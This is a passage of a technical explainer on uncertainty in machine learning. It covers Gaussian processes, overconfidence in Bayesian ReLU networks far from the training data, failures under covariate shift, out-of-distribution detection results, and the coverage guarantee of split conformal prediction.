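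Haußmann and colleagues compared several of these methods on points from two interlocking half-moons, one per class, after removing all training points from a square in the middle. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo most cleanly separated noise where the classes overlap from disagreement where data were missing. With variational inference, uncertainty was also high in the empty square, but it appeared as noise. Both methods had an expected calibration error of 0.032 on held-out points, compared with 0.052 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.066 for a single network. Good calibration on ordinary test data therefore doesn't show that a method can tell noise from missing data.

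### A model that returns to its prior

In a Gaussian process, the behaviour that people hope for far from the data follows directly from a formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with no weights involved. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together before any data come in. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

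$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}\big(K + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $k_*$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, $K$ holds the kernel values among the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the data reduce it. If the kernel is local, meaning that it falls to zero as two inputs move apart, every entry of $k_*$ approaches zero far from the data, leaving only the prior variance.

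Suppose someone wants to know the strength of the material at 300 degrees. The prior for the strength is centered on a typical value with a standard deviation of 10 units, and its kernel is $100\,e^{-d^2/(2 \cdot 50^2)}$ for two temperatures $d$ degrees apart. A single measurement at 100 degrees, with a standard error of 1 unit, is 10 units above the typical value.

| Temperature | Predicted difference from typical value | Standard deviation |
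|---|---|---|
| 100 degrees | +9.9 | 1.0 |
| 150 degrees | +6.0 | 8.0 |
| 200 degrees | +1.3 | 9.9 |
| 300 degrees | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At 300 degrees the measurement has no effect, so the prediction is the prior. This reflects the lack of data, but the 10 units are an assumption. If the material melts at 200 degrees, its strength may fall by much more than 10 units.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared a Gaussian process classifier with neural networks on artificial two-dimensional data. Nearly all the training points lay within about 30 units of the centre, and the test inputs were either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away. The Gaussian process gave each of the two classes a probability of about 0.5, with high uncertainty. Ensembles of ReLU networks and Monte Carlo dropout almost always gave one class a probability of about 1, with almost no spread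 among the individual predictions that each method combined.

Averaging didn't help those networks because their predictions agreed. They had presumably all learned the same trend outwards from the centre. On one of the two datasets, the networks' probabilities in the sparse outer part of the data were close to the true frequencies, while the Gaussian process was underconfident. Extending a trend can give the right answer, but because the networks agreed, comparing their predictions couldn't reveal that they were extending one.

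The Gaussian process also depended on its settings. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, the automatic tuning pushed the prior variance towards zero as the training set grew. The probabilities correctly stayed near 0.5, but their reported uncertainty was close to zero everywhere.

### A bell curve over the weights of a ReLU network

The features that a ReLU network computes usually grow with distance from the training data, rather than fading as a local kernel does. A Bayesian ReLU network's average score and the spread of its scores therefore both increase, so its variance doesn't return to a fixed prior value. Its confidence depends on the ratio between the average and the spread.

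Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig analysed this ratio for two-class classifiers in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020). Such a classifier needs only one score $a$, which the logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ turns into the probability of the first class. Suppose the earlier layers are fixed and compute a list of features $\phi$, and the last layer's weights follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score then also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu^{\top}\phi$ and variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$.

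The average of the logistic function over a bell curve has no exact formula. The standard workaround replaces the logistic function with the cumulative bell curve $\Phi$, which has nearly the same shape, takes the average exactly, and then converts back. The result is $\sigma(z)$, with a softened score

$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

With no uncertainty about the weights, the denominator is 1 and $z$ is the ordinary score. When all layers are uncertain, the formula is the same except that the network's output at the mean weights replaces $\mu^{\top}\phi$, and the gradient of that output with respect to the weights replaces $\phi$ in the denominator.

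Consider a network with one feature and one last-layer weight, whose posterior has mean 2 and variance 1. The point estimate uses the weight 2. At a feature value of 1, its confidence is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the Bayesian confidence is 0.84. At a feature value of 10, the point estimate's score is 20 and its confidence is 1 to eight decimal places. The softened score is

$$z = \frac{2 \times 10}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} \times 100}} = \frac{20}{6.35} = 3.15$$

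which gives a confidence of 0.96. Moving farther away hardly changes this. For large feature values the 1 under the root stops mattering, the feature value cancels, and $z$ settles at $2/\sqrt{\pi/8} = 3.19$, which also gives 0.96.

The confidence stops there because increasing the feature value doesn't change the sign of any weight drawn from the posterior. Far from the data, each weight gives a probability of almost exactly 1 if it is positive or 0 if it is negative, and a larger feature value only moves that probability closer to 1 or 0. A bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1 puts 97.7% of its probability above zero, so 97.7% of the weights favor the first class. The formula gives 0.96 instead of 0.977 because its last step, the conversion back to the logistic function, is approximate. Almost all of the total entropy is now mutual information, but it comes to only 0.16 bits out of a possible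 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence always has such a ceiling. For a distribution over the last layer only, as an input $x$ moves outwards by a growing factor $\delta$,

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma\big(|z(\delta x)|\big) \le \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is the length of the vector of mean weights and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the posterior variance in the direction where it is smallest. For a distribution over all layers, the bound is

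$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma\big(|z(\delta x)|\big) \le \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the slope of the network's score in the last linear region that the ray enters, and $J$ describes how $u$ changes with the weights. The smallest singular value of $J$, $s_{\min}(J)$, measures this change in the direction where it is smallest.

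Both ceilings are below 1 if every direction has some variance and, for the second, $s_{\min}(J)$ is above zero, but they can still be extremely close to 1. If a last layer has 100 weights with a mean of 0.5 each, and the smallest variance is 0.01, the ceiling is about $2 \times 10^{-35}$ below 1. The actual confidence may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Softening never changes the sign of the score, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Under the Laplace approximation, a wider prior lowers confidence more, and as the prior variance shrinks to zero, the network behaves like the point estimate again. But a wide prior also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to give good probabilities on ordinary images and low confidence on images of random noise.

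They then tested classifiers with more than two classes, which the theorems don't cover, on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the mean confidence and the value it would have if all classes were equally probable.

| Training images | Equal probabilities | Ordinary network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
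| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 10% | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer version did best on three of the datasets and hardly helped on the fourth. It was also fast, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the whole CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer version in the table. These results probably overstate how well the method works somewhat, because the tuning had already used noise images.

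Last-layer Laplace gave only a small gain on realistic unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-10 classifier received pictures of house numbers, the method lowered its mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but confidence on CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The score for telling the two kinds of image apart by confidence rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing. Confidence on familiar inputs fell further in the two-class experiments. For the two CIFAR-10 classes hardest to distinguish, mean confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise, which is almost ideal, but from 96.3% to 76.4% on ordinary test images.

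### Adding infinitely many features

The ceiling exists because the average score grows in proportion to distance, while the score's variance grows with the square of distance. The standard deviation therefore grows at the same rate as the average, and their ratio approaches a constant. To bring confidence all the way down, the variance has to grow faster than the square of distance.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the problem to the finite number of ReLU units. Once an input is far enough out, no further units switch on, so no new source of uncertainty enters. Their remedy adds infinitely many ReLU features, evenly spaced along each input dimension and pointing away from the origin. A feature that switches on at $c$ has the value $x - c$ beyond that point, and its weight is random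 with mean zero. At a distance $x$, every feature with $c$ between 0 and $x$ contributes, and the variances add up to

$$s^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{s^2 x^3}{3}$$

where $s^2$ sets the overall scale. The added variance grows with the cube of distance. The denominator of the softened score then grows as $x^{1.5}$ while the numerator grows as $x$, so the score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{x}$ and the confidence tends to one half.

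The next table extends the example with one weight, using $s^2 = 0.03$ and taking the feature value to be the distance itself.

| Distance | Point estimate | Bell curve over the weight | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

For a classifier with $C$ classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class's probability tends to $1/C$ as the input moves away from the training data in any direction. They treat the network as linear in its weights and use a multi-class version of the bell-curve approximation.

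The added features form a Gaussian process whose variance is zero at the origin and tiny around it. If the training data are centred and scaled to lie near the origin, the extension barely affects predictions there. It also leaves the average score unchanged, so it can be added to a Bayesian network after training. The extra uncertainty comes from a built-in rule that confidence must decline with distance, not from anything in the data.

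A photograph of an unfamiliar object, though, is usually no farther from the origin in pixel values than the training images are. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also added features to the network's hidden layers, where an unusual image may lie farther from the training images than in pixel values. They tuned the scale of the added variance on ordinary images and scrambled and blurred versions of them, then tested the result on five collections of unfamiliar images per dataset. With thresholds that accept 95% of normal images, adding the features to last-layer Laplace reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10, and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. Tuning on the scrambled images also made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse, because one scale setting per layer can't give high variance to unfamiliar images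 and low variance to normal images close to them.

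## When does a Bayesian network become wrongly confident?

A Bayesian network is uncertain about an input only if the networks in its average disagree about it. They may agree because the data determine the answer, but also because of the prior, the approximation to the posterior, or a design that prevents any of them from behaving differently. The networks can also disagree too much when the data leave some weights free to take arbitrary values, which spoils predictions that a single network gets right.

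### A prior that leaves no room for disagreement

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a minimal example. A model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ is the true one. A few measurements in one small region rule out $h$. The posterior then puts all its probability on $g$, so the model is certain even at inputs far from the measurements. The inference is correct and so are the predictions, but the model's uncertainty can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

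A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so more of them fit the data. Whether these functions disagree far from the training data still depends on the prior over functions, which follows from the network's design and the prior over its weights. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, tested common designs without approximating the posterior. They used the known result that as the layers of a Bayesian network become infinitely wide, with the prior variance of each weight shrinking to match, its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process formula then gives the exact posterior, and the type of unit determines the kernel.

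With a local kernel, the prior variance is the same at every input, and training points reduce it only nearby. The remaining uncertainty at an input is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data there.

The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the size of the input, and the link between two inputs depends on the angle between them as well as on their sizes. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no added constants. Making the input ten times larger then makes the output exactly ten times larger, whatever the weights are. For two inputs at an angle $\theta$, seen from the origin, the prior correlation between the outputs is

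$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

and one exact measurement at the first input leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$ of the prior standard deviation at the second.

| Angle between the inputs | Correlation | Share of prior standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.88 | 47% |
| 90° | 0.32 | 95% |
| 180° | 0.00 | 100% |

The table doesn't include distance. An input a thousand times farther out in the same direction has no uncertainty left, because every network of this design continues the same straight line. Added constants weaken the effect, but the dependence on angle and size remains.

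D'Angelo and Henning also drew 50 training points from two concentric rings, leaving the centre and the space between the rings empty. The local kernel gave high uncertainty in both empty areas, but the ReLU networks did not. When Henning and colleagues sampled the weights of ordinary-width networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the networks behaved much like infinitely wide ones, so the problem is not limited to infinite width.

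A designer can choose units that produce a better kernel. D'Angelo and Henning show that a network with cosine units has a nearly local kernel, and that its uncertainty in two dimensions looks like that of the local kernel. A radial basis function network also comes close, but its uncertainty falls again far from the origin because its prior places few basis functions there.

The advantage of local kernels disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to separate two handwritten digits, and measured how well uncertainty distinguished the test images from pictures of clothing. The ReLU kernel scored 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing, and local kernels scored between 0.893 and 0.990 depending on their length scale. When the eight remaining digits replaced the clothing, the ReLU kernel scored 0.884 and the best local kernel 0.892. A local kernel measures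 distance between pixel values, and by that measure some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images than some ordinary test images are. Pixel distance does not explain the ReLU kernel's good score. In the slices of image space that D'Angelo and Henning plotted, the points where that kernel was most certain barely looked like digits.

The prior over weights matters as much as the type of unit. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that if every weight has a normal prior with variance 1, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin before training. D'Angelo and Henning compared a prior of this kind with one that narrows as layers get wider. Both fitted the same data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed vastly. Some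 methods choose a weight prior to imitate a well-behaved Gaussian process, but only inside a region that the designer specifies, so the designer has to know beforehand where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

High uncertainty away from the data also conflicts with good prediction there. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy measurements of a sine curve with a local kernel and with a periodic kernel, whose functions all repeat. The periodic kernel cut the squared error on held-out points from 0.029 to 0.014. Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the measured range, because under its prior the pattern continues. This confidence is correct if the curve does continue to repeat and wrong if it stops repeating just beyond the last measurement, but the evidence inside the range favours the periodic kernel in both cases. Li and colleagues found the same conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs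 and generalising to them, and no choice of prior removes it.

### Weights that the training data never test

A Bayesian network can do badly on corrupted images even when its posterior is approximated well. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and others ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image classifiers, using as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. This largely ruled out poor approximation, which researchers had long been able to blame for a Bayesian network's failures. The resulting networks were more accurate than large deep ensembles on ordinary test images but did worse than a single ordinary network on heavily corrupted ones. With the strongest pixelation of CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network got 44% right and the single network 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points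 better on the original images.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data never test. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are black, with the value zero, in every image. A weight $w$ on such a "dead" pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of all the other weights $\theta$, the posterior splits into two factors:

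$$p(w, \theta \mid D) \propto \underbrace{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}_{\text{no } w} \; p(w)$$

The posterior for $w$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead finds the single most probable setting of the weights, which has $w = 0$ because the prior for $w$ peaks at zero.

Suppose 100 border pixels are dead, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value Izmailov and colleagues used. Noise in a test image then sets all 100 pixels to 1. Each ReLU unit in the first layer now receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. A unit that receives 1 from the digit itself will switch off in 16% of the sampled networks. In the single network, the extra input is exactly zero.

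In a model that is linear in its weights, the random amounts cancel in the average because they are positive as often as negative, and Izmailov and colleagues prove that such models do not have this problem. A ReLU unit prevents this cancellation because it passes on positive amounts and blocks negative ones. A ReLU unit that should output zero but receives a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 outputs 0.4 on average.

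Dead pixels are the most visible case of a problem that occurs in every direction in which the training inputs don't vary. If two sensors always give the same reading, the data determine the sum of their two weights but not the difference between them. When one sensor fails, the prediction depends on that difference. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by examining the first-layer weights along each direction of variation in the images. Where the images hardly vary, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while those of the single network were close to zero. Noise in the 50 directions of least variation made the Bayesian average's predictions much worse but barely affected the single network's. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally.

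The table gives accuracy for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. The middle column shows results for mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

| Test images | Single network | Mean-field | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
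| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Striped | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The closest approximation to the posterior did worst on five of the six altered sets. Mean-field inference is partly protected because it is a cruder approximation. In the two-sensor example, it can't represent a posterior in which the sum of two weights is known but their difference isn't, because that requires correlated weights. A deep ensemble is safer still, because it averages networks whose untested weights are all near zero. On brightened and foggy digits, one convolutional Bayesian network's accuracy fell to chance, while an ensemble's stayed above 90%.

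Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not treat corrupted images as impossible to classify, because people can still easily recognize most of them. This responds to a possible defense of Bayesian networks, that corrupted images are unfamiliar inputs, so high uncertainty is the right response and accuracy doesn't matter. The probabilities didn't consistently make up for the lost accuracy either. At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was better calibrated than the single network overall but much worse calibrated than a deep ensemble. For pixelation and one kind of noise, it was both less accurate and worse calibrated than the single network.

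Very small training sets cause a similar problem, because there are many directions in which a few images don't vary. When trained on 50 digits, the single network got 66.4% right and the Bayesian average got 53.4%. With 100 digits, the figures were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal.

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a prior that depends on the training inputs, though not on their labels. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the first-layer weights of each unit get the prior

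$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior variance in any direction is $\alpha$ times the variance of the training inputs in that direction, plus $\epsilon$. For a dead pixel only $\epsilon$ is left. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, each dead weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the 100 noisy pixels of the example add a random amount of about 0.1 instead of 1.

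With this prior, a convolutional network's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% on noisy digits and from 90.7% to 96.5% on digits with scattered black and white pixels. It helped little on brightened or foggy digits, where the corruption shifts every pixel the same way, so Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that limits the sum of the weights in each filter. The first prior also didn't help when they added ten pixels to the training images that revealed the label, then removed them at test time. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior constrains their weights only loosely.

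The remedy can also make the network miss unusual inputs, because with weights near zero on all the dead pixels, it hardly reacts to anything that appears there. Its members no longer disagree at random about a noisy digit, but they would also agree about an image that differs from a digit only in those pixels. As with the periodic kernel, the prior improves predictions by making the network ignore some differences, so those differences can't signal that an input is unfamiliar.

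### Gaps that the approximation hides

An input can lie outside the support of the training distribution and still have data on every side. Suppose someone measures the strength of a material only near 0 and near 100 degrees. Many curves fit both groups of measurements but differ at 50 degrees, so a Bayesian network should be less certain there.

Foong and colleagues prove that two of the most popular approximations can't express this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs themselves switched on, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. A convex function has no hump, so the variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at those points. For mean-field distributions the result covers certain lines, including every line through the origin. If $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of the origin, and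 $r$ lies between them and closer to the origin than either, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

Rescaling the temperatures so that 0 degrees becomes −1 and 100 degrees becomes 1 puts 50 degrees at the origin. If the standard deviation is 0.1 units at both ends, then at 50 degrees it is at most $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01} = 0.14$ with a mean-field distribution and at most 0.1 with dropout. These limits hold for every mean-field or dropout distribution, so changing the prior or training longer cannot raise them.

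The reason is that both methods treat the output weights as independent. With the hidden layer fixed, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\, h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the output of ReLU unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is the final constant. Each $h_i(x)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Correlated weights would add further terms, some of them negative. Those could cancel the variance at the data and leave it high in between. For dropout this is the whole proof. Mean-field distributions also vary the hidden layer, which adds a term that isn't convex but still obeys the weaker limit.

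Exact inference for a straight line also has convex uncertainty, so convex uncertainty alone doesn't make a model a bad approximation. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what the exact posterior looks like on two separated clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data. But D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of infinite-width ReLU model too certain between their rings, so even exact inference seems to raise uncertainty in only some gaps.

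Foong and colleagues also prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired on a bounded region, as long as dropout is again not applied to the inputs. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a match, and when they trained deeper networks in the usual way, similar overconfidence in gaps often remained.

The Laplace approximation does better here if it is combined with linearization, which replaces the network with a linear function of its weights, accurate near their trained values. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linearized Laplace, a method then already decades old, handled gaps far better than mean-field inference. It also notes that the standard benchmark splits of the time didn't test gaps properly, which helps explain how the problem went unnoticed. Predictions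 depend on how the posterior is used as well as on its shape. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) compared two ways of making predictions from the same Laplace posterior. Of all the methods tested, using the linearized network was the best at detecting unfamiliar images, and sampling weights for the original network was consistently the worst.

### When no network in the model is right

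Averaging over weights accounts for doubt about which network is correct, but it takes for granted that one of them is. D'Angelo and Henning make this assumption explicitly. Without it, more data can make a Bayesian model more confident in a wrong answer. Under standard conditions, a growing data set concentrates the posterior on the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{train}}} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big) \Big]$$

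where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The average runs over training inputs only. The posterior settles on the model that is least wrong where the data are, and nothing in the formula refers to any other place.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that the epidemic, whose early growth rate is 0.2 per day, grows exponentially forever from a single case, and that only the growth rate is unknown. If the early counts give a posterior for the growth rate centered at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the forecast for day 100 is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million infections, with a one-standard-deviation range of 180 million to 1.3 billion. With a hundred times as much early data, the standard deviation falls to 0.001 and the range narrows to between 440 and 540 million. If the city has a million inhabitants, both forecasts are impossible, and the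 extra data have only made the second more precise. The dead-pixel problem is the reverse, because there the posterior fails to narrow at all.

Neural networks are much more flexible than an exponential curve, but mainly within the range of the training data. There, this kind of error may be small, because a large enough network can closely match any continuous function on a bounded region. Along any ray, however, every ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line, so an average over such networks leaves out the possibility that the trend later turns. Ulmer and Cinà extended their result on single classifiers to variational networks and ensembles. As one feature grows more extreme, the uncertainty of these averages also settles at a fixed level, whether measured by confidence, entropy, variance or mutual information.

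The 2025 experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues include a clear example of a trend that reverses. In their first dataset, the second class becomes more common with distance from the centre, reaching 81% of the points at about 30 units. Beyond that it becomes rarer, and the formulas that generated the data imply that at 700 units practically every point would belong to the first class. Few training points lie far enough out to show this reversal. At that distance, the near-certain predictions from the ensembles and dropout networks were for the second class, so they were wrong. In the second dataset, the second class keeps becoming more common with distance, so the same prediction was correct.

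Grefsrud and colleagues trained each method on between 250 and 10,000 points. All six methods were fairly well calibrated where data were plentiful. Far outside that region, an ensemble of neural networks with an added loss meant to keep its members in disagreement also made extreme predictions, as did evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. More training data did not make predictions there less extreme. Changing the network size, learning rate or penalty on the weights mostly made no difference, and the networks that did make moderate predictions had learned the task badly.

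When both classes had the same distribution, the correct prediction was 0.5 everywhere, but far from the training data the predictions of three of the neural methods varied greatly with direction. Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may be the wrong family of functions for this purpose, and that other types of unit might do better. Their data had only two dimensions and no natural limits, so the result applies more to measurements that can grow without bound than to photographs.

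### Detection scores

The problem looks milder in tests on images. The 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments included two such tests, both with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The scores measure how well each method separated ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialized detectors, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far a network's internal features are from those of the training classes.

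| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The Bayesian networks did slightly better than the ensemble, and a distance measure beat both. In the experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 0.958 on the same pair, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, well above the 0.881 in the table. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the network and its training were different, but they suggest that the choice of network and training can matter more than whether the network is Bayesian.

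Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, report a much larger advantage. They trained mean-field Bayesian networks and ordinary ones on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits, then tested how well several scores detected images of clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The table gives averages over the four collections.

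| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The ordinary network was a weak baseline because Raina and Schmah trained it only to fit the labels, while the Bayesian network's prior also penalized large weights. With 500 images, the ordinary network was worse than guessing on average, mainly because it was more certain about characters from other alphabets than about digits. Part of the Bayesian gain must come from having a better classifier. That would also explain why Izmailov and colleagues found the opposite ranking in accuracy on small training sets. Their single network had a weight penalty, and their Bayesian network used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo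 instead of the more robust mean-field method.

The two networks were more closely matched in Raina and Schmah's second experiment. Both started from weights trained on ImageNet and then learned CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images. Their accuracies were 86.1% and 88.0%, and their entropy-based detection scores were 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the Bayesian one. Mutual information, which is supposed to isolate lack of knowledge, scored only 0.687, which Raina and Schmah attribute to the choice of prior. The best result, 0.926, came from averaging the raw class scores over the posterior and taking the largest. Using the ordinary network's largest score gave 0.907.

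The two approaches can be combined by making every member of a deep ensemble a Bayesian network, but the gain is again qualified. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), small ensembles of this kind were better than ordinary ones at both predicting familiar inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones. With 10 or 20 members, they still detected unfamiliar inputs better but predicted familiar ones worse than ordinary ensembles of the same size. The best posterior approximation for detection depended on the dataset and the network.

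## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

The Bayesian methods above failed because the prior, the approximation or the family of functions didn't suit the data. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't depend on getting any of these right. It comes from a counting argument and applies only when that argument's assumptions hold.

### Split conformal prediction

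Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a target coverage of $1 - \alpha$, it works like this:

1. Train a model on one part of the data. Use it to define a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is larger the worse the answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for the input $x$.
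2. Compute the scores of $n$ other labelled cases, which form the calibration set.
3. Let $k$ be $(1 - \alpha)(n + 1)$, rounded up to a whole number. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, or infinity if $k$ is larger than $n$.
4. For a new input $x$, return every answer whose score is at most the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

When the model predicts a number $f(x)$, the simplest score is the residual, $|y - f(x)|$, and the prediction set is the interval $f(x) \pm \hat{q}$. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest residual is 2 units, $\hat{q}$ is 2 and the interval for every future prediction is $f(x) \pm 2$ units.

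For classifiers, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with a score equal to one minus the model's probability for the label. If the threshold is 0.8, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

The theorem says that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and their scores have no ties, then

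$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Exchangeability means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite list.

The proof uses only the rank of the new score. Training finished before calibration began, so the same scoring rule applies to all $n + 1$ cases, and their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n + 1$. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank among all $n + 1$ scores is at most $k$. The probability of this is $k/(n+1)$. Since $k$ is at least $(1 - \alpha)(n + 1)$ and exceeds it by less than 1,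 both bounds follow. Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds when they occur.

With 99 calibration cases, the coverage is 90/100, or exactly 90%. With 100 cases, $k$ is 91 and the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. With eight cases, $k$ is 9, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every possible answer.

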